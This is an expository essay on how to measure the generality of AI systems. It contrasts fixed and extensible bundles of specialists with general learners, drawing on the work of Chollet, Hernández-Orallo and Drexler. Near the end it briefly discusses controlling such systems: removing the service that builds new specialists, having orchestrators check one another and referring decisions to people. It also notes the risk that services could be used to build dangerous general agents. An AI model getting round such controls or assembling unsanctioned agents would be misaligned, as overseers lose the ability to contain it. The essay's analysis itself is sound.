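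The first principal component explained 79% of the total variance. In Zhu's three-factor model, the first factor explained 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and adjusting for release date lowered that to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15 that Zhu had decided beforehand to count as substantial. Its 95% interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely. With one row for each underlying model instead of each configuration, the drop was 24 points. Zhu also reports that Ryan Kearns made a comparable adjustment for model scale on an older leaderboard, which lowered the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

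These adjustments can remove too little, because two models released on the same day may still have had very different budgets. They can also remove too much. If newer models really do have more general ability, subtracting the time trend removes some of that ability too. Zhu explicitly says that the part that tracks release date includes real progress.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its economic scores. Three factors predicted 81%, but the average predicted better than the factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. The number of factors found in such studies also depends on the analyst's rules. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60.

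An examiner could use predictions like these to spot a system that scores far higher in one domain than expected from its other results. The system may have had special preparation for that domain, and the examiner could follow up with new questions. A bundle with equally good specialists in every domain would not stand out.

### A measure of generality for one system

The methods described so far require scores from many systems. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a measure that works for a single system. They reason that no system with limited resources can do everything, so they define a fully general system as one that can do every task up to some level of difficulty. They separate a system's capability, meaning how difficult a task it can do, from its generality, meaning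 how consistently it succeeds on easier tasks.

Let $\psi(h)$ be the proportion of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve,

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh.$$

The spread measures how far the successes depart from a clean cut-off, with everything solved below it and nothing above:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}.$$

Generality is $1/S$, so a perfectly clean cut-off gives infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. Three invented systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show how it behaves:

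| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 6 and none above | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% of tasks at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Only tasks above difficulty 4 | 6 | 6.9 | −1 |

If the tasks are spread evenly over the difficulties, all three systems solve 60% of them. The middle row could describe a bundle with flawless specialists in six of ten equal domains and nothing for the other four, which gives it a domain count of six. If every domain has the same mix of difficulties, the system in the top row scores 60% in all ten, so its count is ten with a pass mark of 60% and zero with a pass mark of 70%. The generality measure avoids this jump, and it can reveal the bundle's gaps even if the examiner never sorts the tasks into domains.

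Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter-series puzzles, which ask for the next or missing letter in a sequence. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but failed simple ones that followed a different rule, which an average score would not have shown.

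The same study shows that a group's general factor can be a poor guide to how general its members are. In a maze test with 496 participants, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some participants were very general by the new measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also note that a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists.

The measure depends heavily on how the examiner defines difficulty. For 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one definition and 0.11 with another. Within a single kind of puzzle, the examiner can often derive difficulty from a feature of the puzzle, such as the number of items to remember. But law, chemistry and translation have no agreed common scale of difficulty. The examiner could call a task hard if most other systems fail it,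 but the result would then depend on which systems the examiner chose.

Even with a perfect scale, the measure would not distinguish a bundle from a learner. A fixed bundle of ten specialists, each able to solve everything up to difficulty 6 in its own domain, gets the same perfect score as a single system that can do this in all ten domains. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure only to skills that the subjects already had. They suggest that a version for learning would define difficulty partly by how much training and exploration a new task allows, and they describe that as a research programme for years to come.

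### From many systems to one

A regulator usually has to judge one system, and correlations between tests can't be calculated from one system's scores. The regulator has to use correlations found among other systems and assume that the new one resembles them. This assumption may be reasonable for an ordinary language model, but it is doubtful for a bundle. A correlation between law and chemistry scores among single models gives little reason to expect that a company that bought a good law specialist also bought a good chemistry one. Reynolds makes the general point that a factor loading, the strength of a test's link to a factor, measures an association in a fitted model and does not identify a mechanism inside a system.

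The borrowed pattern can also change with the population, even if the system stays the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that anyone can add copies of an unusual AI system to a population until the other systems look unusual. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original models because so many were variants of one another, and note that there is no accepted rule for what counts as a distinct model.

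A stronger general factor does not necessarily mean that the systems are more general. Suppose twenty general learners all score 100% in every domain. Their scores do not vary, so they cannot be correlated and no general factor can be found. In the fifty bundles with different budgets, however, the first component explains 63% of the variance. A regulator who took a large first component as the sign of general learners would therefore misclassify both groups.

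## Skill compared with the ability to acquire skill

Domain counts and correlations are both based on test scores, which measure what a system can already do but not what it could learn to do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that testing more tasks still does not measure the ability to learn if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can build knowledge of those tasks into the system or train it on more data.

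### How developers buy skill

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using knowledge of chess that IBM's engineers had built into it. But neither the program nor the engineers' method was useful for much besides similar board games.

Chollet describes a lookup table for a video game to show what data alone can do. The table pairs situations in the game with good moves, and for a new situation it returns the move stored for the most similar one. The rule for judging similarity determines the table's power to generalise, which stays the same however much data it holds. But a developer who can generate unlimited play can fill the table until almost every situation has a close match, and then it will play very well.

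Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could beat top players, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar environments have made this view of neural networks out of date. The argument about evidence still holds, because developers can still get a high score through enough training on a task, whatever the best models can do.

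Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned the game. A chess program, however, may play well because engineers built the skill into it. In that case, Chollet argues, the skill comes from the engineers' intelligence, and the program has none of its own.

Chollet separates two meanings of "generalise". In the weaker sense, a system generalises if it handles situations it has not met before. In the stronger, "developer-aware" sense, its developers must not have met them either. A fixed bundle whose legal specialist answers a new question about contracts generalises in the weaker sense. To generalise in the stronger sense, it would need to cope with something like an unpublished dance notation its developers had never seen.

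### The learner and the program it produces

Chollet's formal definition separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from a "skill program", which does the task. An algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, for example, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. Training repeats these steps:

1. The system writes a skill program without seeing the next situation.
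2. The task presents a situation, and the program responds.
3. The task scores the response and returns feedback.
4. The system uses the feedback to update itself.

When training ends, the system produces a final program. In the evaluation phase, that frozen program handles a new series of situations without further input from the system that wrote it. Skill is the program's average score over all possible evaluations of this kind.

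On these definitions, a domain count of ten means that skill programs reach the pass mark in ten domains. The count does not show what produced those programs. The programs in a fixed bundle came from developers and training runs that are not part of the bundle, whereas a general learner can produce more programs itself.

Chollet adds that the frozen evaluation serves only to define skill. A child keeps learning during a school exam, and a real test of an AI system likewise involves the whole system. A domain test could therefore measure learning, but only if it contained something the developers had not prepared for.

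### Difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet measures the producer by how much new skill it gets from what it already had and what it was shown. He uses algorithmic complexity, written $H(s)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string $s$. $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ given $r$ as input. Programs are strings, so these lengths can be used to measure how much of one program is already present in another.

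Let $\text{Sol}$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in evaluation, and let $\text{TrainSol}$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})},$$

or the share of the solution that is still missing if one has only the simplest program that fits the training examples. If $\text{Sol}$ is 1,000 bits long and it takes another 600 bits to get there from $\text{TrainSol}$, the difficulty is 0.6. If $\text{TrainSol}$ already passes the evaluation, the difficulty is zero.

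The simplest rule that fits the training data can fail on new data. Suppose the training data label the point −0.75 "false" and the point 0.15 "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it gets −0.1 wrong if the correct label there is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

The full measure uses a stricter version of the difficulty, $GD_{IS}$, which also supplies the learner's starting state for free. It needs two more quantities. Priors, $P$, are the share of the solution that the starting state already accounts for:

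$$P = \frac{H(\text{Sol}) - H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{start})}{H(\text{Sol})}.$$

Experience, $E$, adds up the relevant new information in the training data, step by step, as a share of $H(\text{Sol})$. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and meets it again, that information counts again. Priors therefore cannot exceed 1, but experience can. The intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is

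$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{IS}}{P + E} \right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the skill required on task $T$, $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it, and the sum covers every course of training $C$ that brings the system to that skill, with each weighted by its probability. A system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

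Suppose that three systems end up equally skilled at one task. For simplicity, let $\omega_T \theta_T$ be 1 and let all three always succeed:

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution to $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Ready-made specialist | at most 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | at most 0.053 |

The two learners see the same examples, but the slow one needs many more passes through them. The fast learner's priors and experience add up to 0.3, so it contributes 0.6/0.3, or 2. The slow learner's add up to 1.2, so it contributes 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. Each of the three systems would score one in a domain count.

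The specialist's priors lower its score in two ways. They enlarge the denominator, and they shrink the numerator, because a starting state that contains 95% of the solution leaves at most about 5% to find. Gaining skill from large amounts of training data can lower the score in the same two ways. If the training examples cover everything in the evaluation, the simplest program that fits them will also pass the evaluation, so the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Ten specialists built this way for ten domains announced in advance would have a domain count of ten but score close to zero on Chollet's measure.

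### Drexler on learning and competence

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a similar distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), but for a different reason. He worried that definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. We would still consider the expert intelligent if a drug stopped them from forming long-term memories. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. Each released version of a system can be fixed software that does its job without learning anything further.

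Machines can also acquire skill in ways that people cannot. A developer can pool the experience of thousands of running copies, train an improved version and send it to all of them. A bundle could therefore go from a domain count of zero to ten overnight by downloading skills, without learning anything itself.

Chollet wanted to stop people from mistaking skill for intelligence. Drexler wanted to show that an AI system can be extremely competent without being able to change, and so without the instability that change might bring. Drexler's argument supports the idea that a fixed bundle is safer than a general learner that covers the same number of domains. But Drexler also treats learning as one more capability, which a separate component can supply by building new systems instead of modifying itself. A regulator who tests only the released product may therefore be testing a system that cannot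 learn, while the company keeps the component that can learn.

### Frozen models that learn from the prompt

Deployed language models complicate the division between the learner and its frozen program. Their weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed in use. The models can still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops, an account that goes back to OpenAI's work on GPT-3. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a very wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the trained model uses the examples in the prompt to adapt to one task without changing its weights.

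The inner loop can amount to a temporary change of program. Most language models are built from a repeated unit called the transformer block. Dherin, Munn and colleagues showed in *Learning without training* (2025) that running a block with a prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without the prompt but with slightly altered weights. The equivalent change in weights lasts only while the prompt is present.

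Chollet's definitions allow such a model to count as either a learner or a program, depending on what the examiner chooses to call a task. A skill program may have a working memory and adapt within its task. If the task is "answer whatever people type", the model is a single frozen program, and a hundred lines of dance notation are one more situation for it to handle. If the task is "read this notation", the model is the learner, and the program it has produced is the model with those hundred lines in its memory.

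That choice also affects what counts as priors. An examiner who starts measuring before training treats the text in a model's training data as experience, while one who starts when the company releases the model treats the same text as prior knowledge. The domain count is the same either way, but Chollet's generalization difficulty and his measure of intelligence may change.

Models also differ in how they use a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which copying a nearby example and following the rule led to different answers. About a third of the models tended to copy. An examiner using the dance notation could check for this by placing a similar-looking line with a different meaning just before each question. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can apply knowledge that appears only in the text they are given. The best model,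 GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of its 1,899 tasks, but that result is now several model generations old.

Learning can also last beyond a single prompt while the weights stay frozen. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, let AI agents play repeated rounds of chess, small-board Go and Hex. After each round, the model reviewed its games and revised a store of notes, strategies and small programs. The next round began with an empty context and this store. Singh and colleagues then scored the agents on separate games that the model never reviewed, and defined plasticity as the gain in score per unit of learning cost:

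$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{start}}}{\text{cost}}.$$

In the harder of the two chess settings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five checkpoints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. If the pass mark were 30%, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail chess when tested with an empty store but pass after 20 rounds, even though its weights were the same.

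Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play, but GPT-5.6 Sol learned more efficiently and would rank above it by plasticity. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's average scores in the three board games and measured the gain up to the point where most of the rise was over. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per \$1,000 of learning cost, and Claude Fable 5 gained 57. The rate can exceed 100 because the learning cost far less than \$1,000.

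Plasticity is easier to measure than Chollet's efficiency, but it counts dollars instead of relevant information, so a change in a company's prices would change the result. It also doesn't account for prior knowledge, which matters a great deal in chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models played worse in positions that their training was less likely to have prepared them for. Cost can still distinguish systems with similar scores. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on ARC, the puzzle test Chollet designed to accompany his definition, differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

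### No learner is general over every possible problem

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity in the board games, but its average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds of NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game. Learning efficiently in one set of tasks does not guarantee learning efficiently in another. In the most general case, mathematical results known as the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

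Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, because each of the 16 other inputs can have any of 19 outputs. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions map 0 to 0, one nineteenth map it to 1, and so on. Someone who considered all the functions equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about the output for 0.

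Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged. But the formula

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits all three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. (The "mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19.) The two functions are related in the same way as "green" and "grue", and we prefer one of them because of an assumption that we brought with us.

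Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning the right assumptions from earlier problems. Predicting the next problem from a series of past problems is itself a learning problem, and if every series is equally likely, the past problems give no information about the next one.

It follows that no learner, human or otherwise, can be general in an absolute sense. Chollet points out that people are good at finding short routes on small maps but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. His measure therefore includes a scope, which he argues should be tasks relevant to humans, and he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense.

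Others want to drop the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, call limited generality a contradiction in terms. They report that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of the three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

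That disagreement is largely about a word, and neither side's position prevents a comparison of learners within a stated scope. The theorem itself depends on treating all possible problems as equally likely, and the problems people care about are nothing like a random sample of them. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner that favours short programs and has access to all the information already available. They prove that a rival predictor can beat it only by a limited amount:

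$$\text{loss of ideal learner} - \text{loss of rival} \;\le\; \text{extra information in the rival} + c.$$

The loss measures how badly the ideal learner or its rival predicts a sequence of data. The extra information is whatever the rival's code contains about that data beyond what the ideal learner could already look up, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the data. This makes precise the idea that developers can give a system skill by building in information. A specialist can beat the ideal learner in the specialist's field, but its advantage cannot exceed the information about the field that its developers put into it, plus $c$.

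No computer could run the ideal learner, so a regulator still has to choose a scope. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the standard of success and the resources allowed. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. The claim "this system is a general learner" would have to become something like "given a hundred examples and an hour, this system learns at least 80% of the notations drawn from this collection". Someone has to choose the collection, just as with the domains in a domain count, but here the examiner can publish a description of the collection and keep the individual notations secret.

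### Estimating the quantities

Even with an agreed scope, nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly. To find $H(\text{Sol})$, an evaluator would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The best program found so far gives an upper limit on $H$, but dividing one upper limit by another does not give a limit on the ratio. Suppose the shortest programs are 600 and 1,000 bits long, so that the difficulty is 0.6. If the best programs found so far are 700 and 1,500 bits long, the estimate is 0.47, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. For a domain such as law, nobody would know how to start writing the shortest adequate program.

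Chollet proposed the formula as a guide for designing tests and hoped for computable approximations. He thought measuring prior knowledge in full was impractical, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The system that needs less experience to reach that level is then the more intelligent one. Large language models are hard to compare this way because their prior knowledge comes from enormous collections of text, and even their developers may not know how much of it bears on a particular test.

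The required level of skill can also affect the result. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, and that most learning has no definite end. A fixed target provides an end point, which answers part of this objection, but different targets can favour different learners. If one learner reaches 50% after ten examples and 90% after a thousand, and another reaches 50% after fifty examples and 90% after two hundred, the first is more efficient when the target is 50% and the second when it is 90%.

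Majumdar adds that no algorithm can correctly determine whether a system has general intelligence for every possible system. An examiner can still test one system on a random sample of new tasks and estimate, with a margin of error, how well it learns them.

A test based on learning could also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a test built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. A system that quickly learned every new notation might still be slow to learn carpentry or diplomacy.

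### The case for measuring performance

Given these difficulties, some researchers would leave learning ability out of evaluation and measure breadth of performance directly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to replace intelligence with "generality", which they define as expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)].$$

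$Q$ gives the probability that each task $t$ comes up, and $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on it, from 0 to 1. They also want evaluators to report how a model's success varies with difficulty, using Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of spread.

They object mainly that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of it predict little of practical value. They compared models' scores on ARC with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other. If broad performance can come from overlapping demands between tasks, they argue, a hidden capacity called intelligence adds nothing useful to the explanation.

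This is persuasive for someone choosing software. A company that needs contracts summarised and invoices checked has no reason to care how efficiently the system learned to do these tasks. The mismatch with LMArena shows that the two tests measure different things, but it is weaker evidence against Chollet, who never claimed that efficient learners would give the answers people like best.

Expected performance also has a statistical advantage over a plain domain count if the evaluator draws tasks at random from $Q$. If a system would pass half of all tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 10 percentage points with 25 random tasks and 5 points with 100. More questions per task cannot substitute for more tasks, since an evaluator can't learn how a system does in chemistry by asking it a thousand questions about contract law. Dhar and colleagues derive a result in which they can substitute,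 but an intermediate step in their derivation contradicts this result, because that step contains an error term that depends only on the number of tasks.

Dhar and colleagues explicitly define generality as observed performance across tasks, not as generalisation in the sense used in learning theory. Their measure therefore cannot separate a bundle from a learner, and they do not intend it to. They give the example of three engineers who build robots for sport. One optimises for handball, badminton and polo together, and the resulting robot is good at all three. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. But the successful engineer knew about polo beforehand. Three separate programs in one robot, one for each sport, could have earned the same expected score.

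Goldfeder and colleagues object to performance-based definitions on practical grounds, because the evaluator has to keep testing a growing list of tasks. Speed of adaptation to new tasks is a more direct measure. Dhar and colleagues consider the changing list a strength, since an evaluator can always draw a fresh sample when people start using AI for new things.

Repeated testing would eventually reveal a difference between a fixed bundle and a general learner. If $Q$ shifts towards tasks that the bundle has no specialist for, the bundle's expected performance will fall, while the learner's should recover with practice. A company that can switch suppliers may be able to wait for this to happen, but a regulator who wants to restrict general learners needs to know before the tasks change, and so has to test learning itself.

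## Broad ability assembled from specialised services

A fixed bundle would fail a test of learning, but an extensible bundle, which can build new specialists, might pass. In a 2019 report, Drexler gave the most detailed account of an extensible bundle, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that it would amount to general intelligence.

### How Comprehensive AI Services would work

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation and aircraft design are both services. Large services use smaller ones, so an aircraft design service might use one service to simulate airflow and another to estimate costs.

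Drexler expected AI systems to specialise for much the same reasons that companies employ both chemists and accountants. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so separate systems can learn them at the same time. Merging the two jobs in one opaque system would only hide the division of labour inside it.

A large collection of services needs a way to find the right one for each request. Drexler pictures a space in which every task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and a broad service is a large tile. If no service can do a task, the task falls in a gap between tiles. The system would handle a request like this:

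1. It turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the kind of task, its subject and the type of output required.
2. It compares this vector with a stored vector for each service and sends the task to the nearest one.
3. If no service is near enough, it passes the task to a service that trains new specialists. This costs data, computing power and time, but only on the first occasion.
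4. If the known training methods do not work for that kind of task, it turns to services that do AI research, which look for better network designs, training algorithms or data.

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a request $q$ and a service $k$, it is

$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{|q|\,|k|},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose four numbers represent how much a task involves law, translation, chemistry and bodily movement. A request to explain a Portuguese contract might be (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). Its similarity is 0.8 to a pure law service and 0.6 to a pure translation service, so it goes to law. A request to read the choreographer's unpublished notation might be (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.95). The nearest service is translation, but the similarity is only 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would recognise a gap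 and train a new specialist. A fixed bundle could at best decline the task.

Real systems learn vectors with up to thousands of numbers, and searching them is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that found the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. The online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. So a very large library of services would not be hard to search. Steps 3 and 4 are much harder, and the claim to generality depends on them.

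Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, explains that a collection of narrow services could cover everything because creating a new service is itself a task that a service can do.

Drexler concludes that a broad, integrated and extensible set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". It could do science, engineering and long-term planning, like the AGI people usually imagine, but it need not be a single agent with goals of its own. Its parts could compete with and criticise one another.

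### Fixed and extensible bundles

Let $C$ be the set of tasks that a system can do today, and let $R(b)$ be the set it could do after spending a budget $b$ of time, data and money on new tasks. For a fixed bundle, $R(b) = C$ for every $b$. For both an extensible bundle and a general learner, $R(b)$ grows with $b$. A domain count samples $C$ and does not measure $R(b)$.

How different an extensible bundle looks from a general learner depends largely on the budget. Suppose the bundle's training service needs two days to build a specialist from the hundred lines of dance notation, while a general learner needs twenty minutes:

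| System | Reads the notation after an hour | Reads it after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bundle | No | No |
| Extensible bundle | No | Yes |
| General learner | Yes | Yes |

An examiner who allows an hour would group the two bundles together, but one who allows a week would group the extensible bundle with the learner. Only the fixed bundle differs in kind from a general learner. The extensible bundle differs in how fast it gains new skills and how many examples it needs, which are the quantities Chollet compares in his measure of intelligence. In his terms, the service that builds specialists is the learner and the specialists are its skill programs.

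The boundary also depends on whether the engineers who extend a system count as part of it. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing large general models with "societies" of small ones, each trained on carefully chosen material from one field. A small general-purpose model would divide up each request. For a question about a new drug, it might query a legal model and a biochemistry model, which would then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues expect such a society to approach the breadth of AGI as it gains specialists. If engineers have to build each new specialist, the software is a fixed bundle that becomes extensible only when the engineers are counted as part of the system. A test lasting one afternoon would measure only the fixed bundle, even if the company added fifty specialists over the following year.

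Adding separate specialists leaves the existing ones unchanged, which is a practical advantage over training one model on one task after another. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support software, trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on four tasks in turn. The model scored 99.5 on the first task when trained only on that task, but 25.9 after training on the other three as well. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the score fell less, from 97.8 to 78.6. An extensible bundle could therefore be slower than a general learner to acquire a skill but better at keeping it.

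A bundle of specialised services might also be easier to control than a general learner. Its developers can test each new specialist before releasing it, and they can stop the bundle from gaining more specialists by removing the service that builds them. In a general learner, the same network may do both the work and the learning, so there may be no separate part to remove.

This advantage disappears if the bundle can build anything its users request, because someone could ask for a general learner. In the discussion of Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why people would not assemble an AGI from the services, or use them to design one, as soon as they could. Shah replied that Drexler would see little reason to, since the services could already do whatever the AGI could. Shah himself doubted this and thought unified agents seemed to work better. Drexler's report lists help with building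 dangerous AGI agents as one of the risks of AI services.

### Patchwork AGI

An extensible bundle might also form without anyone designing it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". They imagine a network of AI agents that have complementary skills and pass work to one another. The network would be generally intelligent, although no single agent in it would be.

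The paper's example is a financial analysis report. Agent A takes the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that no single agent could produce alone.

The group may still be less reliable than its members. Its work has five steps: A divides the task, B, C and D each contribute a part, and A writes the final summary. If each step is done correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no agent catches any mistakes, the whole report is correct only $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the time. With a pass mark of 80%, every agent would pass at its own step, but the group would fail in financial analysis. The group's figure could be considerably higher if agents checked each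 other's work.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour such networks. The strongest general models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and then need software to coordinate them. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents find and use one another's skills and tools. The network could become general slowly, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces an orchestrator that divides tasks better. That change could sharply raise the network's domain count even if every specialist stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues also think a network might not need a central orchestrator if agents buy or borrow skills directly from one another. Some participants could be people hired for narrow jobs.

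The change might go unnoticed because evaluators usually test individual systems. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. This test still counts domains, so it would not show whether a group could handle anything new. They also propose tracking how quickly new collaborations produce new capabilities, which is more useful for this purpose because it measures how fast the group's abilities grow.

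### Where the generality lies

Agent A's job can be easy or very hard, depending on what clients ask for. If every client wants a financial report on a listed company, a short script could run the search, extraction, analysis and summary steps in order. If a client asks why a firm's Lisbon office keeps losing engineers, A has to work out which facts would matter, which agents could find them, and whether the answers make sense together. An orchestrator that could do this for almost any request would have much of what people mean by general ability, even if the agents under it were narrow.

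*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build "bounded multi-agent systems", in which designers limit what each agent can see, know and do. A company assistant, for example, should not give one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication all at once. The paper accepts that such systems will have less general capability for the same computing power, in exchange for failures that are easier to trace and contain. But it warns that if coordination needs a fully general agent with unrestricted access to information and tools, the designers have brought back the single general system at a higher level.

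They suggest giving orchestrators narrow routing duties, having several orchestrators check one another, publishing the rules for allocating tasks, and referring safety-critical decisions to people. But the more closely an orchestrator follows rules written in advance, the more the whole system behaves like a fixed bundle, and it will fail on requests like the one about the Lisbon office.

Hyland and colleagues also use "bounded" mainly to mean limited in capability, not in the ability to learn. One of their examples is a chess program that stores positions and the best move it has found for each. It is narrow, but it improves as it sees more games. They also describe a system that finds a first solution by flexible problem-solving and then saves it as a reusable skill for a narrow agent. This system is an extensible bundle, and its generality comes from whatever finds the first solutions.

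For familiar tasks, choosing a specialist seems to need very little general ability. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) gave 14 models the same 294 questions, which covered seven types of task in three languages. A perfect router, which always picked a model that would answer correctly if there was one, would have got 31 more questions right than the best single model. A simple table that assigned one model to each type of task captured 19 of those 31, and a table that also used the language captured 22. The tables were built and scored on the same answers, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. The study also cites a comparison by Li and colleagues, covering 33 models and 21 datasets, in which several recent, more elaborate routers did not reliably beat the best single model.

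Routing a task to the wrong specialist can greatly lower the score. In the customer-support study, a specialist in writing chatbot replies scored 18.1 on question answering, compared with 39.6 for the question-answering specialist. On summarising dialogues, it scored 14.4, compared with 53.0 for the summarising specialist.

Some evidence suggests that general models make better routers. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes a router that predicts which of several models will do well on a request from signals inside one "scout" model as it processes that request. Compact general-purpose models were more effective scouts than larger specialist models, and the small model Phi-3 Mini gave the most accurate routing overall. A router may therefore need some breadth, but apparently less than a leading model has, at least for specialist tasks such as school mathematics and short programs.

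A good router can also combine specialists so smoothly that someone who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect several models. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) presents a system that combines specialists token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. It matched or beat the mathematics specialists at mathematics and the programming specialists at programming, and users did not have to say which kind of question they were asking. But the system had specialists in both fields, so these results are evidence of good coordination, not of an ability to handle fields where it has no specialist.

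### Whether a bundle can be intelligent

Philosophers and scientists also disagree about whether a large enough bundle would count as intelligent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes intelligence as increasingly efficient problem-solving, which it sums up as "less is more". It distinguishes intelligence from emergent capabilities, which are new abilities that appear as a system grows or reorganises itself. One such ability, which the paper does not count as intelligence, is three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1% to 80% as a language model grew from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters.

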